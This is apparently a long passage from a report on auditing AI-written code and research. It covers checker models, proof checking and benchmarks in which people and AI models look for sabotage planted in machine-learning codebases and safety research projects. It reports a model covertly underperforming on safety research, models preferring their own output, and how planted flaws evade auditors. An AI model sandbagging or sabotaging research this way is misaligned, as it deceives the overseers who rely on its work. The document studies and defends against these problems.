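It may work better to give the warning some effect even if the developer ignores it. In the sabotage experiment, 9% of participants preferred a checker model that only displays warnings, 70% preferred one that suggests a repair they could accept or reject, and 19% preferred one that deletes the malicious code first and reports back later. Anthropic's automated check blocks a risky command, and Claude then looks for a safer way or asks the user. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking for permission. A team could also require a second person to investigate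 each warning before anyone can add the code, but with 59 false alarms for every real one, people would soon look for ways around the rule.

### When an agent changes many files at once

Coding agents often change many files at once, and 55% of the developers in Wu and colleagues' survey found large or multi-file changes difficult to review. In *Does Order Matter?*, Rahman, Codabux and Roy (2026) studied how the number of files affects review, using 330,343 past changes to 182 software projects. The changes were not limited to AI-written code. With each additional file in a change, the odds that any given file received a reviewer comment fell by about 8.7%. At that rate, if a file in a two-file change had a 50% chance of getting a comment (an invented figure), a file in a 20-file change would have about a 16% chance.

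A file may have no comments because the reviewer read it and found nothing wrong, so Rahman and colleagues also checked whether the next change to the same file was a bug fix, which would suggest the reviewers had missed something. This happened for more than 60% of files in changes of two or three files, 35% in changes of ten files, and more than 59% in changes of over 20 files. The measure is crude, since the later fix may concern an older bug, and small changes may differ from large ones in other ways. Still, the figures don't support the common advice that smaller changes are always safer. A reviewer who sees only two files may lack the context to notice their problems.

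The order of the files also matters. Review tools usually list them alphabetically, and many reviewers start at the top. Rahman and colleagues cite an experiment in which 106 people were 64% more likely to find a bug in the first file than in the last. The effect was small in their own data, where the share of files that soon needed a bug fix rose from 56.7% for files listed first to 61.5% for those listed thirtieth. A team could easily counter this by having two reviewers start from opposite ends of the list, or by shuffling the files for each reviewer.

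The size of a change also matters when comparing AI agents. *Beyond Bug Fixes* (2026) examined bug fixes that agents had written and projects had accepted. Some agents seemed to leave more quality problems than others, but the size of their changes explained most of the difference. A team that switches to an agent that seems better may therefore gain little if it keeps accepting changes of the same size. Yang and colleagues found that AI reviewers also catch fewer bugs in larger changes, so handing the review to an AI doesn't remove the problem.

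Heander, Sergeyuk and colleagues (2026), in *Trust-Calibrated Code Review*, designed a tool that marks the risk of each file and line in a large change to help people decide where to look. In an initial workshop, 17 practitioners voted on which problems were "dangerous", and 12 of their 17 votes went to problems of trust. One difficulty is that an AI agent presents low-confidence code in the same way as high-confidence code. After watching a demonstration of the tool, 63% of 43 practitioners expected it to reduce their overall review effort, but the researchers didn't test whether it helps people find more flaws. If the agent that wrote the code also supplied the marks, it could label its own malicious file as safe.

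### Checklists

*AIRA* (Parris, 2026) proposes a 15-item checklist for reviewing AI-written code. Most of the checks are for programs that fail without reporting an error. For example, a program might fail to save a customer's order but report success. Parris suspects that AI models learn to write such code because the people who rate their work penalize a crash more heavily than a wrong answer.

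Thirteen of the checklist's 15 checks can run automatically, and the other two need a person. Parris ran an automated scanner on 955 files attributed to AI and 955 written by people, and it reported 0.435 serious problems per file in the AI group and 0.242 in the human group. Some of the reported problems may be deliberate design choices. The test didn't involve human reviewers, so it can't show whether the checklist would help them find more flaws. The checklist offers little protection against sabotage, because code that steals data can still report all its own failures accurately.

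Research-Driven Engineering Leadership suggests a shorter list for that purpose. A developer would have to explicitly approve a few kinds of change, including new network destinations, new outside software that the program relies on, and edits to login or payment code. This targeted check suits data theft well because stolen data has to leave through some connection. It would not help against a saboteur who wanted the shop to miscalculate some prices.

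The newsletter also recommends logging every outgoing connection from an agent's sessions. Software can compare the log with a list of approved destinations, so this check doesn't depend on anyone reading the code. It covers only connections made while logging is on.

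## AI models as checkers of long papers and proofs

Most mathematical papers come without Lean code, so someone has to read the argument. A checker model can also read it. In November 2026, readers used several such models to check a 940-page draft written entirely by people.

Ravi Vakil, a Stanford mathematician and president of the American Mathematical Society, posted the draft on November 20, the day Alpöge released the Riemann proof. Alessandro Masullo had spent about 12 years on the draft, which proposed a proof of the generalized Riemann hypothesis. Vakil wrote in *Hurried Announcement* (Vakil, 2026) that Brian Conrad, Masullo's former adviser, had studied the draft for months and that it looked good so far. The plan had been to spend a year polishing it. According to Torres, about eight hours after posting the draft, Vakil added that several people had reported problems "identified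 with the assistance of different AI models."

Some of the gaps were easy to see. A formula by André Weil equates a sum over primes with a sum over zeros of the zeta function, and in 1998 Alain Connes found a version that works for finitely many primes. Masullo wanted to extend Connes's version to all primes. *黎曼猜想一夜被“证明”两次* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet APPSO, reports that the section that should join the primes together has a heading on page 514 and a footnote reading "Include section." Chapter 13, which should derive the Riemann hypothesis, is two pages of headings and placeholders. A text search for "??" would also find the draft's 17 broken cross-references.

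AI helped more with judging how much the gaps mattered. APPSO describes a reader on the forum LessWrong who skimmed the draft with an AI tool, found the first six chapters mostly complete, and thought the formulas for individual primes might be a real contribution. But the missing step, from individual primes to all primes, is critical and probably the hardest, because by Weil's formula it is almost equivalent to the hypothesis itself.

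Cailianshe's *历时12年的纯人工黎曼猜想证明草稿《素数的音乐》仓促公开* (2026), a Chinese news agency report, adds two less obvious objections from readers who used AI, that a key calculation may be wrong and that one inference doesn't hold. Masullo said the draft was not ready to circulate and that he had known it contained many errors. Conrad said a major revision was under way.

This episode can't show how accurate the models were, because Vakil heard only the objections that people thought worth sending, and nobody counted the false ones they discarded. The episode also doesn't show that the models read more carefully than Conrad, whose extensive feedback Masullo was still working into the draft.

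### Errors found and false alarms

*When AI Co-Scientists Fail* introduced a benchmark called SPOT in 2025 to measure how well models find errors in published research. SPOT contains 83 papers with 91 errors, each serious enough to prompt a correction or retraction. The researchers confirmed the errors with the papers' authors and human annotators.

The best model, OpenAI's o3, found 21.1% of the recorded errors (its recall), and only 6.1% of its objections matched one (its precision). It raised about 315 objections, nearly four per paper, and found about 19 errors. A reader would have to check about 16 objections to find one recorded error, though some of the others may have pointed to real errors that nobody had recorded. The other models scored close to zero.

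The models' confidence was uniformly low, so a reader couldn't use it to pick out the good objections. Experts who looked at the models' reasoning found mistakes like those students make when they misunderstand the subject.

Models have improved greatly since o3, so its scores are weak evidence of what a checker can do at the end of 2026. In tests by Qiu and colleagues and by Venturim and colleagues, the best models were right more than 80% of the time on the narrower task of comparing a formal statement with its source. But those models were given the two passages to compare, while on SPOT the error could be anywhere in the paper.

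SPOT also can't show how often a checker would clear a sound paper, because every paper in it has an error. A benchmark for grading proofs needs sound proofs as well as flawed ones, and it should require checkers to locate the flaw. Suppose a proof has a sign error in step 12, but the checker objects to step 5, which is correct. If only the verdict were scored, the checker would get credit for calling the proof flawed, even though its objection would lead the author to repair the wrong step.

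### The whole text or one section at a time

The simplest way to use a checker is to give it the whole text and ask it to find errors. If the text is long, the model may check it only superficially, or the text may not fit into its input. The auditor can instead submit one section at a time, which makes the model more likely to work through each step.

Masullo's draft has faults of both kinds. Chapter 11 states that all but finitely many primes contribute nothing, but doesn't specify which values of the symbol v this statement covers. A model that reads only that section could notice this. Chapter 14 relies on a theorem that chapter 13 never states, and a model that sees only chapter 14 would probably assume the theorem exists and check what follows from it.

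An auditor can get most of both benefits by giving the model each section with the definitions and theorem statements from the rest of the text, but without the other proofs. The model can then check whether an earlier theorem exists and whether its conditions hold where the author uses it. For example, it could detect that an author has proved a lemma for prime numbers and applied it to 6.

Reading by section also produces more false alarms. If a model tends to raise about four objections whenever someone asks it to find errors, a 14-chapter draft read one chapter at a time would get about 56.

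### Several independent passes

The SPOT paper compared eight independent runs and found that models rarely rediscovered the same errors. It treats this as evidence that the models are unreliable, and it is a good reason not to depend on a single run. But another run may also find something new, so an auditor could run the checker several times and follow up every objection from any run.

A checker that misses 79% of errors in one pass would miss 0.79⁸, or about 15%, in eight independent passes, and so find 85%.

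The gain is much smaller if the checker has blind spots. Suppose it can never detect 70% of errors and has a 70% chance of finding each of the others. A single pass still finds 21% of all errors, but further passes soon stop helping.

| Passes | Errors found with no blind spots | Errors found with blind spots |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21% | 21% |
| 2 | 38% | 27% |
| 4 | 61% | 30% |
| 8 | 85% | 30% |

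The overlap between passes helps distinguish these cases. A second pass finds only 21% of the errors found by the first if the checker has no blind spots, but 70% with the blind spots in this example. The rarity of rediscoveries on SPOT is therefore encouraging, although 85% is probably too optimistic because some errors are bound to be harder to find than others.

The overlap between two passes also gives a rough estimate of how many errors remain. Suppose one pass finds 10 real errors and another finds 8, with 4 in common. The second pass found 4 of the first pass's 10, so it seems to catch about 40% of errors. If its 8 errors are 40% of the total, the text has about 20. The two passes found 14 between them, so about 6 remain. The estimate is too low if the text has errors that neither pass can recognize, because the calculation leaves them out.

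False alarms also accumulate. At o3's rate, eight passes would produce about 28 false objections per paper if none of them repeated. A person who spent ten minutes on each would need almost five hours to dismiss them. The auditor could follow up only the objections raised in at least two of the eight passes, but if the passes were independent, this would find 53% of the errors instead of 85%. It would also keep any false objection that the model raises every time.

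### Testing each objection

Confirming an objection is usually easier than confirming that a text has no errors, because an objection concerns one place that a reader can check. Anyone can open Masullo's draft at page 514 and see that the derivation is missing, but a specialist would need months to confirm that the other 939 pages are sound.

The best objections include evidence that makes them almost mechanical to check, such as numbers for which a lemma fails or an input that makes a program give the wrong output. A reader can often confirm a sign error, like the one behind OpenAI's three withdrawn papers, by redoing a line or two of algebra. Some objections take much more work to check. To confirm that Masullo's missing step is almost equivalent to the full hypothesis, a reader must know a lot of number theory.

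A false objection can sound as serious as a correct one. APPSO also reported doubts about Claude's Riemann proof, including that small errors in its estimates for sums over primes might add up and ruin the argument. Lean's kernel has accepted every step of that proof, so no such error affects its theorem.

Agents4Science's *Code Audit Report* (2025) makes both valid and mistaken objections to the code for BadScientist, a study in which one AI model fabricates research papers and others review them. Agents4Science is a conference for research by AI agents, and the auditor was Claude Code. The audit correctly objected that the results folder held only a note linking to an anonymous website. It also claimed that two models the code specified, "gpt-5" and "o3", did not exist. Both existed, and o3 was the best model on SPOT. The audit was dated October 2025 but relied on what was available "as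 of January 2025". It rated both objections critical, so a reader could not tell them apart by the rating, but could have done so by opening the folder and searching the web for the models.

A second model can do much of the checking. The auditor gives it one objection and the relevant passage, lets it look things up, and asks it to confirm or refute the objection.

If the second model kept 90% of correct objections and 10% of false ones, o3's precision would rise from 6% to 37%. Those two rates are invented, and the table applies them to SPOT's 91 errors. The first row follows from o3's published scores. The other rows also assume that passes are independent, that false objections never repeat, and that the second model judges each error once.

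| Method | Real errors reported | False objections |
|---|---|---|
| One pass | 19 | 300 |
| One pass, then a second model | 17 | 30 |
| Eight passes | 77 | 2,400 |
| Eight passes, then a second model | 70 | 240 |

Eight passes filtered by a second model leave a person with about 310 objections to read, roughly as many as one unfiltered pass, but 70 of them are real, compared with 19. This takes more computation. The second model may also reject a correct objection if it tends to miss that kind of error itself.

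### Mistakes that models share

These calculations assume that checkers make different mistakes, but two models trained on similar data may make many of the same ones. If neither model's training data covered models released after January 2025, both might report that o3 doesn't exist. Ten more copies would make the same mistake, so their agreement wouldn't be evidence that the claim is true.

Suppose two checkers each miss 20% of errors. If their misses are independent, both miss only 4%. If they miss exactly the same errors, the second checker adds nothing and the pair still misses 20%. In general, if each misses a share u and the correlation between their misses is ρ, the share that both miss is

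u² + ρ × u × (1 − u).

If a checker misses 20% of errors, and its misses have a correlation of 0.5 with those of a second copy, the two together miss 12%. Replacing the second copy with a weaker checker that misses half of all errors, but independently of the first, would lower that share to 10%. An auditor may therefore do better to add a weaker model from another company than a second copy of the best one.

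The weaker model still has to be good enough to contribute. According to figures quoted in the Agents4Science audit, o3 raised concerns about research integrity in 50.6% of its reviews of BadScientist's papers, compared with 8.0% for GPT-4.1 and 5.7% for o4-mini. Even if o4-mini had raised concerns only about papers that o3 passed, the two together would have flagged only 56.3%. The audit could not confirm these figures from the files the researchers submitted.

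Overlap is most harmful between the checker and the author. If a model makes an error because it misunderstands a theorem, another copy of it will probably accept the error for the same reason. A score on papers written by people, such as those in SPOT, may therefore overstate how well a model would check its own work. Masullo's draft was also a favorable case, because no AI model had helped to write it.

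Models may also favor their own work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), the research group Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks from its own research and found that they preferred their own output to better work by people. A team that lets a model choose between its own drafts and a person's could therefore reject a better human draft. Hiding who wrote each draft might not help if the model recognizes its own style or prefers the choices it would have made. It seems safer to ask the checker for specific errors, which somebody else can confirm, than to ask which draft is better.

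### Judging the value of research

An experiment may be correct in every detail and still address the wrong question. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests whether models can recognize this kind of fault. Models chose between the two AI safety research proposals in each of 92 pairs. The best model agreed with experts' labels 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for humans.

With only 92 pairs, a model that guessed would score between about 40% and 60% in 95% of runs, so the best score was barely distinguishable from guessing. Sarah Wang's *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE…* (2026) reports that in a November rerun, two newer models scored near chance and one scored below it. The differences between these models may be noise, but the rerun found no evidence that newer models are better at this, even though AI systems were proving famous theorems by then.

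One likely reason is that nobody can quickly check such a judgment. A model can learn to find wrong proofs from a proof assistant's results, but a research proposal may take years to succeed or fail. Human experts don't fully agree about proposals either, as the 77% suggests. A checker model's objection that a total in a research report is wrong therefore deserves more weight than its opinion that the project was worthwhile.

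### When the checker finds nothing

A checker that behaved as o3 did on SPOT would rarely report that a paper had no errors, since o3 raised nearly four objections per paper. The auditor would usually receive some objections and dismiss them all. How reassuring it is to have dismissed every objection depends on the checker's recall.

Suppose that 20% of papers have one serious error, and that the auditor always recognizes a correct objection and dismisses every false one. With o3's recall of 21%, a paper that passes the audit has a 16% chance of being flawed, only slightly lower than the 20% chance before the audit. With a recall of 85%, the chance falls to about 4%, and with 95% it falls to about 1%.

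The auditor has to know the checker's recall for the kind of error that matters. A checker that finds 95% of algebra mistakes may find few unjustified assumptions, and its recall may be far higher for honest errors than for sabotage. Researchers measure recall for sabotage by planting flaws.

A lack of complaints is also no evidence that the parts the checker didn't read are sound. The Agents4Science audit usefully lists the files it covered and marks three of them as "referenced but not read in detail".

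An auditor can make a clean report more informative by asking the checker to explain briefly why each step holds. A person can then test these explanations. If the auditor draws 60 of them at random and all are correct, the rule of three puts the share of wrong explanations below about 5%. A proof with 1,000 steps could still have nearly 50 wrong explanations, any of which could hide a false step.

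## Planted flaws in machine-learning codebases

Researchers have to plant sabotage to measure how often auditors catch it. Earlier trials of human peer review also used planted errors. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) describes one in which 203 reviewers caught only about a third of the ten major errors, and 68% of them failed to notice that the paper's conclusions didn't follow from its results. In another trial, 522 reviewers found an average of 2.6 of nine major errors, and short training sessions helped only a little.

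In April 2026, Gan, Bhatt and colleagues at Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, extended the approach to machine-learning code in *Auditing Sabotage Bench*. They prepared an honest version of each of nine published AI safety projects, which reproduces one of the project's main findings. They also prepared 11 flawed versions, in which a change to the code or data alters that finding. Each project's paper describes the same method in both versions, so the flaw is always in how the codebase carries it out.

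Each auditor received a paper with its codebase and knew there was a 50% chance of sabotage. The auditor gave a probability of sabotage and five possible fixes, with the most likely first. Gan and colleagues calculated the AUROC from the probabilities, and separately counted how often a proposed fix would repair the flaw. An auditor who correctly suspected sabotage but blamed the wrong setting therefore did well only on the first measure.

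The auditors were three AI models (Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6) and 31 people with AI help. The people had 15 minutes to read the paper and 105 minutes for the codebase, and they received an audit written by GPT-5.2. Gemini was the strongest auditor, according to the newsletter *AI Safety at the Frontier* (2026).

| Auditor | AUROC | First fix was right | At least one of five fixes was right |
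|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, able to run experiments | 0.77 | 42% | 53% |
| People with AI help | 0.68 | 38% | 54% |

Both did better than chance, but neither found the flaw much more than half the time, even with five attempts. The fix rates cover only the flawed codebases, although auditors proposed fixes for the honest ones too. If half of the codebases are honest, only about one in five of Gemini's first guesses points to a planted flaw.

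The gap between Gemini and the people is too small to mean much. With 11 flawed versions, a single success can change a fix rate by nine percentage points. The people also said they relied heavily on AI to understand the code, so their scores don't show what unaided experts could do. Still, they knew they were looking for sabotage, unlike the developers who approved malicious code in the Northeastern experiment.

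### Reading the paper, reading the code and running it

Gan and colleagues tested the models with the paper alone, with the code but no way to run it, and with permission to run experiments. Gemini's 0.77 came from the tests where it could run experiments. The honest and flawed versions have the same description of the method, so someone reading only the paper has little to go on except whether the finding seems surprising.

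Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, used an AI model to look for four kinds of bad practice in AI-written research. One was running several experiments and reporting only the one with the best test score, which looks the same in the paper as running a single experiment. Given only the final paper, the model was right 51% of the time, about the same as guessing. With the code and logs, it was right 74% of the time.

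Running the code without reading it isn't enough either. In *Beyond the Text*, Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026) audited 96 codebases written by AI agents. When run, 33 reproduced their reported numbers, but in 8 of those the code didn't match what the report claimed. An auditor who only checked the numbers would have passed all eight, but the researchers' auditing system, ReAgent, caught seven by reading the code.

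*The Story is Not the Science* (Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2026) compared an AI evaluator with human experts on 30 research projects about the inner workings of AI models. The evaluator agreed with the experts more than 80% of the time when it could run the code. Agreement averaged about 45% when the evaluator could read only the report, or could read the code but not run it. Part of this drop was inevitable because some questions asked whether the code runs. But the evaluator also gave too many projects failing marks when it couldn't run anything.

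Running experiments therefore helps an auditor dismiss suspicions as well as confirm them. If a setting looks wrong, the auditor can change it, rerun the experiment and see whether the main finding changes. It often won't, because most machine-learning experiments are surprisingly robust to small changes. But someone with less than two hours for a codebase can test only a few suspicions this way, and several people in Gan and colleagues' experiment found the time short.

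### Logic, design and omission

Whether auditors found a flaw depended heavily on its type. A logic flaw is a formal error in the code or mathematics, such as dividing a total by the wrong number. A design flaw is a poor choice of settings, prompts or data. An omission is a design flaw in which the author never mentions a choice the experiment depends on.

Auditors usually caught the logic flaws, and Gemini's five fixes almost always included the right one. Auditors did much worse on design flaws. For four of these, every auditor's five fixes included the right one less than 20% of the time. Gan and colleagues consider omissions the hardest kind of flaw, but they base this on watching the audits, and 11 flawed versions are too few to score each kind reliably.

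The order makes sense. Dividing by the wrong number is a mistake in any experiment, so an auditor can recognize it without knowing the research well. A learning rate of 0.001 may suit one experiment and ruin another, so the auditor has to understand the experiment to judge it. To catch an omission, the auditor also has to think of the missing choice, because nothing in the paper draws attention to it.

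AI models seem to have particular trouble noticing omissions. *AbsenceBench* (2025) tests whether models can tell what someone has removed from a document. They did poorly, and did worse when less was missing. Putting a placeholder wherever something was missing helped substantially, but an auditor can't do that without already knowing where the gaps are.

*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) reports the same weakness in AI models that check medical notes against a transcript of the consultation. The researchers paired correct notes with copies that contained one error, and tested eight ways of asking a model to score them. When the error was an added or altered fact, the model gave the flawed note the lower score in 79% to 94% of pairs, counting ties as half. When the error was a missing fact, this fell to between 50% and 63%, compared with the 50%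 expected from guessing.

People may not share this weakness at catching omissions. Fox and colleagues cite a study of AI-drafted messages to patients in which physicians caught omissions about as often as other errors, though they caught only a quarter to a third of each. Auditing research code is a different task, and a person doing it may know too little about the experiment to notice what is missing.

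### Odd code that is innocent

Real research code contains bugs, strange settings and questionable choices that nobody meant as sabotage. Gan and colleagues call these benign distractors. These distractors were the main source of false alarms in the benchmark and also took up places on the list of five fixes.

Suppose a codebase has one planted flaw and six harmless oddities, all equally suspicious. An auditor's first guess has a 14% chance of being right, and five guesses have a 71% chance of including the flaw. With 20 harmless oddities, those chances fall to 5% and 24%. An auditor who notices everything unusual may still fail, because the hard part is deciding which oddity is the flaw.

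AI-written research is likely to contain many such oddities. *FARS* (2026) reports that faults in experimental design were the most common integrity problem, at 22.7%, in 282 reviews of papers by an automated research system. When reviewers could confirm a severe fault in the code, they almost always treated it as a violation, but they usually noted softer faults only as weaknesses. They might well describe a deliberate design flaw as a weakness too.

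In Gan and colleagues' experiment, Gemini, GPT-5.2 and the human auditors were too suspicious, and most of their probabilities were above 50%. Gemini flagged nearly everything unusual and often gave probabilities above 90% or below 20%, despite instructions to be more cautious. Claude Opus 4.6 tended to accept oddities as reasonable decisions. Most of its probabilities were below 50%, even when one of its proposed fixes was correct.

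A team that opened only the reports with a probability above 50% would therefore miss some of Claude's correct fixes and read many of Gemini's false alarms. It would do better to set a separate threshold for each model, using codebases with known answers, and to test proposed fixes even when the probability is low.

Being more suspicious of every codebase by the same amount doesn't lower an auditor's AUROC, but combining scores from people with different habits into one ranking does. Suppose one person gives an honest codebase 70% and a flawed one 80%, while another gives an honest one 20% and a flawed one 40%. Each ranks their own pair correctly, but the combined ranking puts an honest codebase (70%) above a flawed one (40%), so the joint AUROC is 0.75. Such differences lowered the human score in the benchmark. A team could reduce the problem by giving each person several codebases and comparing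 each score with that person's average.

A checker that flags almost everything can also look good if nobody counts its false alarms. Shen and colleagues compared ReAgent with a method they adapted from earlier auditing work by Luo and colleagues. The adapted method caught all 28 codebases that didn't match their reports, but its overall accuracy of 31% implies that it also flagged 66 of the 68 that did. ReAgent caught 23 of the 28 and wrongly flagged 16 of the 68.

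Clearer instructions can remove some false alarms. Dong (2026), in *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, had an AI auditor read short scientific programs eight times each. It flagged 68.7% of the correct programs at least once, sometimes because a program written for one step of a problem didn't solve the whole problem. After Dong rewrote the task to make clear that only the step mattered, that share fell to 36.0%, but the share of faulty programs flagged also fell, from 87.7% to 72.8%.

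In related tests on data and reported results, Dong also found that some items meant to be clean had real defects, which the auditor had correctly flagged. Similarly, in Auditing Sabotage Bench, an auditor who becomes suspicious because of a genuine bug in the original authors' code loses marks, even though reporting the bug might help them.

### Starting from a list of what should be there

An auditor who reads code line by line can miss omissions, because there is no line to check. Before opening the code, it helps to list everything the experiment needs to support its conclusion. For a new training method, this might include a comparison with a simpler method, enough training data, and test data the model never saw in training. The auditor then looks for each item and notes where it is. If the auditor can't find an item, that is a specific objection that someone else can check.

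The evidence for this comes from related tasks. Fox and colleagues had a model list the facts in a transcript and then check whether the note included each one. It flagged 24.6% of notes with an omission and 2.7% of complete notes, compared with 8.3% and 6.5% for the best of the eight ordinary methods that scored notes. Another version listed and checked the facts in a single request and flagged 36.9% and 6.2%. It could also reason at greater length, which may explain part of the gain. Both versions still missed most of the omissions.

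*SciCoQA* (Baumgärtner and Gurevych, 2026) collected 92 real mismatches between papers and their code, and the best models found 46.7% of them. Models were best at noticing steps that the paper describes but the code leaves out, because they could use the paper as a checklist. They were worst at noticing when the paper left out something important in the code, because code is full of details that no paper needs to mention and the model has to work out which of them matter. Omissions in Auditing Sabotage Bench are hard to find for the same reason, and models can't look up the missing item in the paper.

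The agent's plan is another useful list to check an AI-run project against. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) describes agents that planned a comparison and left it out of the code, or planned an ablation (a test that removes one part of a method to see what it contributes) and never ran it. Kimi Code, the agent with the most ambitious plans, had the highest rate of these mismatches, at 33.3%. An auditor can find these mismatches without deciding whether the missing experiment was a good idea.

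When neither the paper nor the plan mentions something, the checklist has to come from people who know the field. Lee, Szegda and colleagues tested this in *Jagged AI in Scientific Peer Review* (2026) on 72 statistics projects by graduate students. One AI reviewer had a 13-item checklist based on published advice, plus notes from the course. In one semester's 16 projects, it objected about 13 times that the students had not compared their model with a simple standard one. The same AI model without the checklist or notes never raised this as a major problem.

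But the checklist affected which problems the reviewer found more than how many. The reviewer without it was better at finding errors in the code, such as a calculation that ran on the wrong data without raising an error. The two reviewers found similar shares of the problems that human reviewers had raised, 36.3% with the checklist and 32.3% without. Bai and colleagues also had the impression that their evaluator found more problems without a checklist. An auditor should therefore audit once with a checklist and once without, and combine the objections.

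A list also can't include a requirement that nobody has thought of. In Dong's tests on general-purpose code, three families of AI auditor all missed the same 57 of 110 faulty programs. Two AI raters judged that in 44 of those 57, the written requirements didn't specify what the program should do in the case where it failed. The auditor should confirm that each item on the list runs and affects the result, since an item can be present in the code without doing anything. One of the codebases that Shen and colleagues audited had a named component that did no real work.

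### What nine codebases can establish

Nine codebases are a small sample of machine-learning research, and one person made the main set of flaws. Someone else might have chosen different kinds of flaws, so the results are better evidence that these auditors miss some sabotage than of how often they would miss it.

Gan and colleagues also asked two AI models to plant flaws, and Claude Opus 4.6 did better. Its flaws were about as hard to detect as human-made ones but easier to locate. The best AUROC against them was 0.80, close to the figure for human-made flaws, while the best auditor's first fix was right 68% of the time, compared with 42% for human-made flaws. Even so, in 27% of cases none of the best auditor's five fixes was right.

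The person planting flaws could try one, run the experiment and drop the flaw if the finding didn't change. An AI agent that did this in real work would leave its failed attempts in the logs, if someone kept logs the agent couldn't edit. The auditors in this experiment saw only the finished codebase, which may have made their task harder than a real audit with good records.

The test may have been too easy in another way, because the projects were public and a model may have remembered the original finding and noticed that the flawed version contradicted it. Baumgärtner and Gurevych found that most of the leading models did worst on the newest papers, which they were least likely to have seen in training. Shenoy, Zang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research*, avoided this problem by auditing new projects with full logs.

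## Audits of whole research projects

Shenoy and colleagues, most of them at Redwood Research, chose ten unanswered AI safety questions, such as whether a model can predict how further training will change another model's behavior. Each project had to be small enough to finish in under two weeks.

One researcher first carried out all ten projects honestly. The researcher then redid nine of them, three of them twice, aiming to reach a different main conclusion. This produced 10 honest records and 12 sabotaged ones. The sabotaged records contain 33 planted flaws, including poor experimental designs and missing experiments. Seventeen are major, meaning the main conclusion stays badly distorted unless someone corrects them. The other 16 weaken the work in smaller ways.

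Twenty-five people carried out 104 audits, three to six per record, and nobody audited two versions of the same project. They received the question, the budget, the final report, the code, the results, and a log of file changes and commands. Most also received two audits written by Claude Opus 4.8. They could question other AI models and run any experiments they liked, with no limit on computing costs. Each audit lasted 90 minutes, not counting time spent waiting for an experiment or an AI agent to finish.

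The auditors knew that about half of the records were sabotaged. After 30, 60 and 90 minutes, they estimated the probability of sabotage and made five specific guesses about what was wrong, each with a proposed fix.

### What the auditors found

After 90 minutes, the auditors gave a median probability of sabotage of 54% for the sabotaged records and 40% for the honest ones. Their AUROC was 0.59 (95% confidence interval 0.37 to 0.77), so they may have done no better than guessing. In Gan and colleagues' study, auditors of finished codebases reached 0.68, though the flaws were different and the auditors had half an hour longer.

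No threshold worked well. Flagging every record given at least a 54% probability of sabotage would catch 51% of the sabotage but also flag 31% of the honest work. Lowering the threshold to 30% would raise these figures to 82% and 73%. The average squared error of the probabilities was 0.264, slightly worse than the 0.250 that auditors would have scored by answering 50% every time.

They did no better at finding the flaws. Counting each planted flaw in each audit separately, the auditors had 155 chances to identify a flaw. They fully identified it 27 times (17%), meaning their proposed fix would have repaired it. They partly identified it 14 times and missed it 114 times. Sixteen of the 33 flaws were not even partly identified by any human auditor.

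### AI auditors

Shenoy and colleagues also gave the records to nine AI models, which could read everything but not run experiments. The table shows the three that found the most flaws.

| Auditor | AUROC | Flaws fully identified |
|---|---|---|
| People with AI help | 0.59 | 17% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.73 | 32% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.74 | 26% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.65 | 27% |

These models are probably better than the human auditors were at identifying flaws, but ten projects are too few to be sure. The 95% confidence interval for each model's advantage includes zero on both measures. The comparison is also partly between newer and older AI, because the human auditors could use only models released by June 1, 2026, which excluded Fable 5.1 and Astra.

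Excluding the first four projects raises Fable 5.1's AUROC to 0.79 and lowers the human figure to 0.51. The researchers had used those projects to develop the AI auditors' instructions, which could have given the AI auditors an advantage on them.

Astra and Fable 5.1 each fully identified a flaw that no person had identified even partly, and people fully identified one that every model missed. No person or model fully identified 13 of the 33 flaws. Five of those 13 were major flaws that no person or model identified even partly.

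AI models do much better when they know what sort of error to look for. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2026) tested models on policy-evaluation papers using a fixed classification of errors. When a paper contained a single error, OpenAI's Codex 5.6 Sol found it 99% of the time. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 27% on whole research projects, which suggests that a model's score on papers with one known kind of error is a poor predictor of how well it would catch a saboteur who can choose any part of a project.

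An AI auditor also has to be trustworthy. *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses evidence that Astra sometimes does worse work on safety research without telling the user. Shenoy and colleagues cite an OpenAI report that Astra completed fewer coding tasks when they were presented as safety research than when otherwise similar tasks were not. Auditing safety research is itself safety research, so a team that relied on Astra for audits would need to check its effort, for example by including records with known flaws.

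### Time, practice and experience

More time helped at most a little. Human AUROC was 0.51 after 30 minutes, 0.56 after 60 and 0.59 after 90, an increase that could easily be due to chance. The number of fully identified flaws rose from 22 to 27 in the second half hour and did not change in the third.

Auditors also abandoned correct answers. Of the 22 flaws they had fully identified after 30 minutes, only 13 were still fully identified in the final reports. In total, 11 fully or partly correct guesses from the first report were missing from the last. If auditors had kept every guess, they would have fully or partly identified at least 52 of the 155 flaws, instead of 41. Inconsistent grading may explain some of these changes, but it would be sensible for auditors to keep a list of every flaw they have suspected.

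Auditors' later audits were no better on average than their earlier ones, even though they learned the correct answer after each audit and some completed as many as ten. The same person had planted all the flaws, so auditors could also have learned that person's habits. Few people did many audits, however, and the later ones involved different projects.

Experience in machine learning or AI safety was not clearly associated with success among the 15 auditors who described their background and had audited sabotaged work. Some experience levels included only one or two auditors, so a real advantage for experts could have gone unnoticed.

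Auditors who spent more on experiments were barely more successful. The correlation between spending and the score for major flaws was 0.18. This doesn't show that experiments are useless, because the auditors chose when to spend money and may have spent more on projects that puzzled them.

The more accurate auditors didn't seem to work differently either. Shenoy and colleagues split 93 audits in half by how accurate their final probabilities were. Auditors had run or reanalyzed experiments in 53% of the more accurate half and 57% of the less accurate half. Only 8 of the 93 audits included a long new experiment, so the study can't show how well auditors would do if they routinely repeated a project's main experiment.

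Larger distortions were no easier to notice. AI judges compared each sabotaged report with the honest one and rated how much the conclusions differed on a scale of 0 to 10. The ratings ranged from 5.3 to 8.9 but had almost no correlation (0.10) with how suspicious people were. A project's budget also made little difference. Auditors found more of the major flaws in projects with more logged file changes (a correlation of 0.53), but with 12 sabotaged records this could be chance.

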